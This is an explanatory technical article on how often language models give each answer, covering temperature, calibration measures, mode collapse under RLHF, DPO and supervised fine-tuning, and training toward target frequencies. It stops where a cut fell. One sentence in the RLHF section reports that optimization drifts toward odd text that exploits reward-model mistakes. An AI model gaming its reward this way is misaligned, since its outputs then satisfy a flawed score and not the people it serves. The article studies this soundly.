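# Training language models to give answers with the right frequencies

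## What does it mean for a model's answers to have the right frequencies?

A language model is a program that continues text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and sampling software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked the same question a thousand times can therefore give many different answers. Usually only the correctness of the answers matters, but sometimes their frequencies matter too. For example, a simulated die should show each face a sixth of the time, and a model simulating a country's voters should answer yes about as often as the voters do.

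The *answer distribution* is the probability of each final answer when someone asks the model the same question many times, starting afresh each time. The *target distribution* is the frequency each answer should have. *Distributional calibration* is agreement between the two.

Models that developers have trained further to follow instructions often give answers with frequencies far from the right ones. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a sentence in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The model put 99.7% of its probability on red, where 50.2% would have been right. Red is a reasonable answer, so the error is visible only across many replies. Concentrating on fewer answers than the target does is called *mode collapse*. The opposite error, in which answers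 are more spread out than the target, is called *over-dispersion*.

### From token probabilities to answers

The fragments, called *tokens*, are words or parts of words. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the *temperature*. At $T=1$ the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between tokens. At $T=0.5$, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top token approaches one. Temperatures above one flatten the distribution, but they make nonsense more likely along with the good answers that the model gives too rarely.

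This is why researchers who want to know what a model has learned sample at temperature one. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) also keep the unlikely tokens that are commonly excluded, and they send each request separately. Users of hosted models may be unable to set the temperature. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user posted an error message in which a GPT-5 model rejected any value but 1. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

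An answer usually takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, each computed given the tokens before it. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, write it as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the string of tokens that follows. That gives a probability for each *string*, which is not yet a probability for each answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of what is really one answer. Suppose a model gives "computer" 0.25, "PC" 0.20 and "tablet" 0.30. String by string, the tablet leads. Add the two wordings together and the computer wins with 0.45.

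Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make the addition explicit. A function $B$ maps every string to a class, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all land in the same one, and the probability of class $k$ is

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Counting only one wording per answer misses the probability the model gives to the answer's other wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this loss by taking the total probability of all wordings of each listed answer, subtracting the probability of the listed wording, and adding up the differences.

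In practice someone has to choose $B$, and the choice affects the measured frequencies. For the marbles, Lovering and colleagues added up the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the same two words with a leading space, and accepted that this would miss longer ways of finishing the sentence. For free text, Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model extract a short canonical answer from each reply. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the diversity of model output, uses a coarser grouping. It counts two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names are one answer. Its automatic classifier matched human judgment on 79 of 100 test pairs. Errors of that size affect any figure for the spread of stories or advice, but they hardly arise for dice.

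A model that reasons at length before answering may settle on its answer during the reasoning, as *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) notes. The probabilities at the last token then describe only what follows from that reasoning. If a model reasons its way to 7 in half of its runs and to 3 in the other half, its answer distribution is 50/50, but in each run the last-token probabilities will put nearly all the weight on one number. The distribution can only be seen by repeating the whole run, including the reasoning, many times.

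The runs also have to repeat the same question, with the options in the same order. Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often picks whichever of two options the prompt lists first, regardless of the numbers. A model that always did this would look perfectly balanced when averaged over both orders of a fair-coin question, even though it would give only one answer to each version. The runs have to be separate requests as well. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that draws from separate requests were roughly fifteen times as far from uniform as draws the model listed in one reply.

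### Where the right frequencies come from

Sometimes the prompt states or implies the target frequencies, as with a roll of a fair die or a draw from a bag of marbles. In these cases the target is exact, and nobody can reasonably dispute it.

An *empirical* target comes from counting. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked models for an English first name "chosen completely at random" and compared the results with the names of babies born in the United States in 2022. They acknowledged that the request is ambiguous, since it could equally mean that every existing name should have the same chance, and used the birth records only as a reasonable baseline. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) take their empirical targets from the answers to three long-running surveys, including the General Social Survey of the United States. An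 empirical target always describes a particular population at a particular date, and a model can match one population but not another.

Other questions, such as *List a capital city in Africa* from NoveltyBench, have many correct answers but no frequencies attached. The usual target is a uniform distribution over the correct answers, which is more a convention than a fact. People would presumably name Cairo more often than Moroni, so a model that matched people's frequencies could be badly calibrated to the uniform target. The uniform target also requires counting the distinct correct answers, which is simple for capitals and very hard for proofs or riddles.

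The remaining case is a question with exactly one right answer, which the model does not know. Its samples also spread over several candidates, but here the target is *the model's own uncertainty*. Nakkiran and colleagues draw fifty samples per question and treat the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the samples as the confidence. The model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where it makes up 70% of the samples.

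This property, *calibrated confidence*, can only hold across a collection of questions. Each question has one correct answer, and a model that knows it should give it every time, whereas a model simulating die rolls should not keep repeating one number. A model can also spread its answers too widely. When base models (those with no training beyond the initial pass over large amounts of text) reasoned step by step through grade-school arithmetic, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Those models were underconfident, and more diverse answers would have made them more so.

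Training can also aim at calibrated confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model for making agreement among its sampled answers track their correctness. Such work is easy to confuse with distributional calibration because both use the same vocabulary and often the same sampling procedure. Baldelli and colleagues say explicitly that they mean the distributional sense. Stating probabilities correctly is another distinct skill. Gu and colleagues describe models whose written reasoning shows a good understanding of the distribution they have to sample from, but whose samples don't follow it.

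### Spread in the wrong proportion

A *diffuse* answer distribution is one spread over many answers, whether or not in the right proportions. An example from game theory shows why the proportions matter. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. His payoff is 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he never leaves. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is $4p(1-p)+p^2$, which peaks at $4/3$ when $p=2/3$. Deciding by a fair coin gives 1.25. If he reverses the best proportions and continues with probability $1/3$, his choices are just as varied, but his expected payoff is 1, the same as if he always continued.

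The driver also has to make a new random draw at each junction. Piccione and Rubinstein show that a single draw at the outset that fixes both choices never beats the best fixed plan. A coin toss between "always exit" and "always continue", for example, averages only 0.5. They mention an older reading in which the driver is an organization whose agents act separately on the same instructions, much like independent copies of one model answering the same prompt. They were mainly interested in a supposed paradox, that the driver has reason to abandon his plan once he reaches a junction. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. This disagreement doesn't affect the plan's value at the outset.

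Gu and colleagues ran a game of this sort with real models. A patrol agent chooses one of four servers to inspect, and an attacker who has watched its habits strikes the one it inspects least. The attack succeeds unless the agent is inspecting that server at the time. The agent's best strategy is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. Gu and colleagues prompted the models to use equal probabilities, but over 1,024 separate calls per model, the attacker's success rates against three recent Gemini models from Google were 96.6%, 99.9% and 99.9%. The models did vary their choices, but variation helps little if it covers only some of the servers. An agent that split its inspections evenly between two of the four would stop no attacks, because the attacker would strike one of the other two.

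### Measuring the gap

One example illustrates all the usual measures. A prompt asks for the number 1 with probability 0.7 and the number 2 with probability 0.3. One model reverses the proportions (30/70), another gives each number half the time (50/50), and a third always answers 1 (100/0). Here $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model's answer distribution. Logarithms are natural, and the two rows for ten draws give averages.

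| Measure | Target (70/30) | 30/70 | 50/50 | 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Different answers in ten draws | 1.97 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Collision probability | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Collision ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.34 | 0.08 | infinite |
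| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| NoveltyBench utility, ten draws | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.73 | 2.24 |

*Entropy*, $-\sum q \ln q$, is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and $\ln n$ for one that gives $n$ answers equally often. *Coverage* is the number of different answers in a given number of draws. Neither involves the target at all, so a high value only means "diffuse". One can of course subtract the target's own entropy, and Lovering and colleagues do. (They call the difference "relative entropy", which in most other writing is a name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a different quantity.)

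The *collision probability*, $\sum q^2$, is the chance that two independent answers are the same. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's to get the *collision ratio*. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and one below 1 indicates over-dispersion. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the target. They extend the idea to answers that never repeat word for word, such as computer programs, by replacing exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

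In the 30/70 column, however, the entropy, coverage and collision ratio are all perfect even though the model has the proportions exactly backwards. These quantities depend only on how large the probabilities are, not on which answers have them. So a method that brings the collision ratio to 1 has restored the amount of variety, which may be all a user wants, but its frequencies may still be wrong.

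Checking the frequencies requires comparing them answer by answer. *Total variation*, $\tfrac12\sum|p-q|$, is the easiest measure to interpret. A value of 0.40 means that 40 of every 100 answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. The *Wasserstein distance* multiplies the share of answers that has to move by how far it has to move. It equals total variation when the possible answers are 1 and 2, and is five times as large when they are 1 and 6. This measure suits numbers and rating scales but makes little sense for first names, which have no natural distances between them.

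The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* can be computed in two directions. Forward KL, $\sum p \ln(p/q)$, is infinite when the model never gives an answer that the target contains, as with the model that always says 1. Reverse KL, $\sum q \ln(q/p)$, is only 0.36 for that model, but it becomes infinite when a model gives an *off-support answer*, one outside the set that the target allows. A model that says 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01 therefore has a nearly perfect forward KL of 0.01 and an infinite reverse KL. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids both infinities by averaging the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

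These measures can rank models differently. Total variation puts the collapsed model closer to the target than the backwards one (0.30 against 0.40), but the Jensen-Shannon divergence puts it farther away (0.12 against 0.08). A claim that a training method "gets closer" to a target therefore needs to specify the distance. The two families of measures are linked in at least one way, because Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's and the target's collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL. A model close to the target by forward KL must therefore have about the right amount of variety. The converse is false, since the backwards model has the right amount of variety but is not close to the target.

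NoveltyBench scores sets of answers without any target distribution. It has 1,100 prompts, 100 written for the purpose and 1,000 selected from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the hand-written ones cover randomness, underspecified facts, creative writing and matters of opinion. For each prompt the model answers ten times at temperature one. The *distinct* score is the number of functionally different answers among the ten. The *utility* score brings in quality:

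$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{1-r}{1-r^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is a rating of the $i$-th answer from 1 to 10, computed from the score of a separate reward model, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The user's patience, $r$, is the chance that he asks for another answer, which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set at 0.8. A repeated answer counts for nothing, and a new answer counts for less the later it comes.

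The models of early 2025 did poorly. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The very small Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74, but its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, so much of its variety was in bad answers. Utility is good at detecting this, but it does not detect wrong proportions. In the example above, with every valid answer rated 10, the evenly split model scores 3.73, higher than the perfectly calibrated model's 3.59, because rare answers turn up sooner when a model gives them too often. The distinct score has the same limitation. One NoveltyBench prompt asks for the roll of a twenty-sided die. A fair die averages about eight different faces in ten rolls, so a model that scored ten on this prompt every time would not match a fair die.

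All of these numbers are computed from samples, so they are noisy. For an exactly calibrated 70/30 model, the observed share of 1s will typically miss by about six percentage points in fifty draws and by one and a half in a thousand, so we shouldn't expect a measured distance of zero even from a flawless model. Statistical tests account for this noise. Gu and colleagues tested samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro against the uniform distribution on the digits 0 to 9 and got a p-value (the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the model had really been sampling uniformly) below $10^{-300}$. That rules out chance, but the size of the error has to be measured with one of the distances, because even a tiny bias would produce a very small p-value given enough samples.

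## Why do post-trained models keep giving the same few answers?

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by *post-training*, which is further training on example answers, on human judgments of answers, or on tasks whose results a program can check. The resulting models, including those of 2026, often have very narrow answer distributions. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times, in separate conversations and at a requested temperature of one. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Asked just to pick a word, the models picked "serendipity" 46% of the time.

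These percentages pool all the models, so they mix repetition within each model with agreement between models. Parikh's figures for single models show that the repetition alone is severe. In eight tries, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.6 different answers on average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about 1.4, and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 about five.

Naming a tree has no exact target frequencies, but people's answers provide an empirical target. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded which example American students thought of first. On average, the most popular answer made up 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' answers. Oak, for instance, came first for only 31% of the students. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could and the data date from around 2004.

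Parikh found that word frequency explains little of the models' preference for certain answers. In only 14 of the 96 categories was the models' favorite also the answer, among those given, that is most common in ordinary text. If the models had chosen among those answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the favorite's average share would have been 12%, but it was 63%.

### Knowing the odds without being able to draw

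To find the cause of the uneven server inspections, Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked the model to use it to draw from a given distribution. In one case, the number was 0.639 and the task was to pick one of seven colors with equal chances. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, multiplied the number by seven, rounded the result down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose the fifth color, purple. Across many such prompts, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters produced digits that passed a statistical test for uniformity. Those with at least 8 billion also passed a test for the bell-shaped normal distribution, which requires a harder calculation.

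Without the supplied number, even the larger models failed both tests. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered every request for a random number from 1 to 100 with 42. Asking a model to generate its own random number first didn't help, because it kept producing the same few numbers. Gu and colleagues also raised the temperature as high as 10, but the samples still failed and more and more of the replies became unreadable. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models worked out the best mixed strategy for a game but then failed to follow it.

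A program that draws random numbers usually keeps an internal state that changes with every draw. A language model answering separate requests has no such state, so the right frequencies have to come from the token probabilities it computes, which are determined by training.

### The distribution that reinforcement learning aims for

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. Left alone, this process tends to drift toward odd text that exploits mistakes in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, the one from which the reinforcement learning starts. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\pi$ the answer distribution being trained, the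 aim is to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is a reverse KL divergence with the reference model in the place of the target, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since $r(y)=\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

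Now divide the denominator by its total over all answers, $Z$, which makes it a probability distribution. This changes the expression only by the constant $\beta\ln Z$. What remains is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore at

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

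A small difference in reward can be enough to produce mode collapse. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one of them earns a reward 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.05$ the odds become $e^2$ to 1 in favor of the better answer, or about 88 to 12. With $\beta=0.01$ they become $e^{10}$ to 1, and the slightly worse answer appears about once in 22,000 draws. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers commonly use values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

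If two answers get the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds stay where the reference model had them, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is the normal case for correct answers in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward. Suppose a reference model is asked to name an African capital, and it answers Cairo 45% of the time, Moroni 5%, and something wrong the other 50%. Ideal training with a small $\beta$ removes almost all the wrong answers, which leaves Cairo at about 90% and Moroni at about 10%. The model still names Cairo nine times as often as Moroni.

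In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases that models collapse because the distribution that training aims for is itself collapsed, not because training is imperfect. They show that with weak penalties or equal rewards, this target distribution tends to be concentrated whether the KL penalty is reverse or forward. This goes against the common intuition that reverse KL causes the collapse by settling on a few answers, and that switching to forward KL would fix it by covering them all.

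The two-answer example can be redone with a forward penalty, $\beta\sum\pi_{\text{ref}}\ln(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$. Its optimum has the form $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c-r(y))$, where $c$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers that start out equal and differ in reward by 0.1, this gives:

| Penalty | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.01$ | Equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
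| Reverse KL | 88 / 12 | 99.995 / 0.005 | same odds as reference |
| Forward KL | 81 / 19 | 95 / 5 | same odds as reference |

So the direction of the penalty matters when rewards differ. At $\beta=0.01$, the forward penalty keeps the less rewarded answer about a thousand times as frequent as the reverse penalty does. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, can argue that a well-chosen divergence makes models trained by RLVR more diverse. But neither direction corrects an imbalance between equally rewarded answers, and both still turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in frequency.

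To get Cairo and Moroni to 50/50 under the usual reverse KL penalty, the rarer answer would need a reward bonus of $\beta\ln 9$, which is 0.11 when $\beta$ is 0.05. Any correction that works through the reward has to supply such a bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method that aims to cover all the high-reward answers uniformly. They report better diversity and performance for language models and for models that generate molecules, with either direction of KL. Uniform coverage is a sensible goal for a list of capitals, but it would be wrong for draws from a bag with 70 red marbles and 30 blue.

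### Is the penalty the culprit?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the expected reward, the other half of the objective, and argues that the penalty only resists the collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, since every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero.

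The formula supports the second view about the direction of the push, because a larger $\beta$ always pulls the optimum toward the reference model. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the top, a model that always gives one of them scores the same as a model that spreads over all of them. The proof of prevention is correct but shows very little, because it only establishes that the probability is above zero, which is true even at one draw in 22,000.

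Slocum and colleagues do have a point about the penalty, though a narrower one than their headline claim. The reverse KL divergence is a difference of two terms, the cross-entropy between $\pi$ and the reference model minus the entropy of $\pi$. The first keeps the text close to what the reference model would write and the second rewards variety. A single weight $\beta$ controls both, so developers who choose a small $\beta$ to let the model move away from its starting point also give up most of the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy a weight of its own, here written $\lambda$, and call the method Soft Preference Learning. The optimum becomes

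$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

In their main example, 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. Under the usual assumptions about how preferences arise, the rewards are the logarithms of these shares, and ordinary RLHF raises the shares to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a neutral reference model, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Setting $\lambda=1$ returns the odds to 4 to 1.

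This restores the division of opinion among the raters, which is the right target only when the frequencies should reflect their opinions. Even then, noise is a problem. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagree with each other 37% of the time, and much of this seems not to reflect real differences of opinion. A model that reproduced all of this disagreement would often give answers that nobody really prefers. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with values of $\lambda$ between $\beta$ and 1.

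Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on small Mistral models against *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a widely used alternative to RLHF that aims at the same optimum but learns directly from the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. In a sample of two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Dr. Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also strings of gibberish, while Soft Preference Learning gave more variety with much less damage to the text. Across all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures. None of the diversity measures tests whether answers appear in the right proportions.

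### Raters prefer the familiar

So far the differences in reward have been arbitrary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they follow a pattern. Psychologists have long known that people like what they have met before and judge easily read text to be truer and better. If raters are like this, then of two equally good answers they will tend to prefer the more conventional one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this *typicality bias* and use the answer's probability under the base model as a measure of how conventional it is:

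$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt. It is the same for every answer, so it cancels.) Inserting this reward into the optimum from above gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\;e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\;=\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

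The exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$ is greater than one whenever the bias is positive, so among answers of equal merit, the trained model gives the base model's most likely answers even more often than the base model did. Suppose that a base model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$. The exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. Sampling whole jokes from the base model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect. The collision ratio relative to the base model is 1.7.

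To test whether real raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer with the higher probability per token under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

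The data support a positive $\alpha$ much better than they support any particular exponent for a trained model. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent would be 6.7, and the first joke would reach 97%. But the fit used log-probability *per token*, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two agree only for answers one token long, so the estimate of $\alpha$ can't be used directly for a joke or a story. Also, of two equally correct answers, the clearer or better organized one may both deserve its higher rating and be more probable, in which case some of the measured "bias" is good judgment.

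If the bias is in the preference data, even a perfect reward model would learn it, and a perfect optimizer would pass it on to the language model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore look for a remedy outside training, by prompting the model for several answers with their probabilities.

### Where in post-training the variety disappears

All of these arguments concern training on rewards or preferences. Most assistants first go through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers raise the probability of example answers, and much of the variety may already be gone after this stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after every stage. They compared three versions trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. For each prompt in 15 sets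 of tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, they drew 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
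| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity in both assistants came from SFT, which uses no rewards and no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the example answers. Think's examples were written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model that perfectly imitates two models with narrow output will have narrow output too. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Its fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This is good evidence that SFT doesn't have to reduce variety, and Skobelev and colleagues find that the direction of the error depends on the model and the dataset. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of source models, since the two sets of examples differ in many other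 ways.

After this, DPO had little left to remove in Think but took 23 points from Instruct, as expected of a method that sharpens whatever distribution it receives. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards without a KL penalty and changed little on average. RL-Zero shouldn't be taken as a recipe, though, because its variants solved 50 to 61% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for Think.

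Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes every model look more repetitive than its probabilities warrant, but Parikh's results showed a similar pattern at a requested temperature of one. Parikh ran the word prompts on the published stages of the larger Olmo 3.1. The share of answers that matched the most common answer across the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, and was 57% to 58% after later stages. Part of the rise occurred because base models often fail to answer the question, so Parikh also looked up the probabilities of about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. So in most categories post-training strengthened an existing preference, much as raising the probabilities to an exponent above one would.

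"Serendipity" seems to have a different origin. The Olmo 3.1 base model never produced it in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14% of responses. Later stages of training reduced its share to 2%. The word is rare in the SFT data, appearing in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, but some of the tool-use examples include a fictional random-word tool, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. Parikh notes that this is only a correlation.

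Some of the variety lost in post-training consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. A base model that gets half of its arithmetic wrong has varied answers partly because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by measuring the diversity of correct answers alone, on six kinds of task with checkable answers. The share of the decline that remained was 83% on prompts with precise formatting instructions, 57 to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of two programming benchmarks. A general figure for diversity lost in post-training therefore overstates the damage, by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

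Switching off a model's reasoning doesn't bring the variety back. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer immediately, the diversity of final answers hardly changed, though accuracy on hard problems fell. Parikh found that 22 of 25 models that allow reasoning to be switched off gave less conventional words without it. Both results can be true, because Parikh's score measures how far a model's words are from other models' words, and a model can repeat an unusual word as consistently as a common one.

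### Base models are not fair dice either

Much of the loss occurs after the initial training. Gu and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions by asking for a random digit from 0 to 9 and reading off the probabilities of the first token, with reasoning disabled. The post-trained Olmo 3 Think put 69% on the digit 3. Its base model was much closer to uniform, though not exactly so, with probabilities ranging from 5.7% to 13.6%. The collision ratio was about 5.1 for the Think model and 1.07 for the base model, and the total variation from a uniform distribution was 0.65 and 0.11, respectively.

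The base model has nearly the right amount of variety, but it picks 4 more than twice as often as 1. If reinforcement learning rewarded all ten digits equally and used the base model as its reference, it would not change that preference.

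## Can fine-tuning teach a model to sample from a stated distribution?

Supervised training can remove such a preference, because developers can specify how probable each answer should be and train the model toward those probabilities. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced this approach in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*. Ordinary SFT takes one example answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and lowers the loss $-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $p_\theta$ is the model's answer distribution. If the developers know the whole target distribution $p^*$, they can put every allowed answer into the loss, weighted by how often it should appear:

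$$L=-\sum_{y} p^*(y\mid x)\,\ln p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This is the *cross-entropy* between the target and the model. Since $-\ln p_\theta=\ln(p^*/p_\theta)-\ln p^*$, it splits into two parts:

$$L=\sum_y p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{p_\theta}\;-\;\sum_y p^*\ln p^* \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)+\text{entropy}(p^*).$$

The entropy of the target doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the loss means lowering the forward KL. For a random number from 1 to 10, the target's entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. A model that outputs five 60% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other nine has a loss of 2.85, which is 0.55 above the minimum. When answers are a single token, each training step raises or lowers an answer's score in proportion to $p^*-p_\theta$, so the score for five falls and the others rise until the model's probabilities match the target. The optimum doesn't depend on where the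 model started, whereas reinforcement learning with equal rewards keeps the reference model's odds.

The loss is a forward KL divergence plus a constant, so it penalizes off-support answers lightly, and only for the probability they take from the allowed ones.

### Numbers, names and biographies

Zhang and colleagues tried this on three instruction-following models from 2023 and early 2024: Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They used *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, in this case less than 0.1% of the parameters. Before training, Gemma and Llama-2 answered 5 more than 60% of the time when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and none of the three models produced all ten numbers in 1,000 tries. After training, all three models produced all ten, with entropies between 2.28 and 2.30. Entropy usually doesn't show whether each answer has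 the right frequency, but with ten numbers it reaches its maximum of 2.30 only when all are equally frequent, so these frequencies were close to the target.

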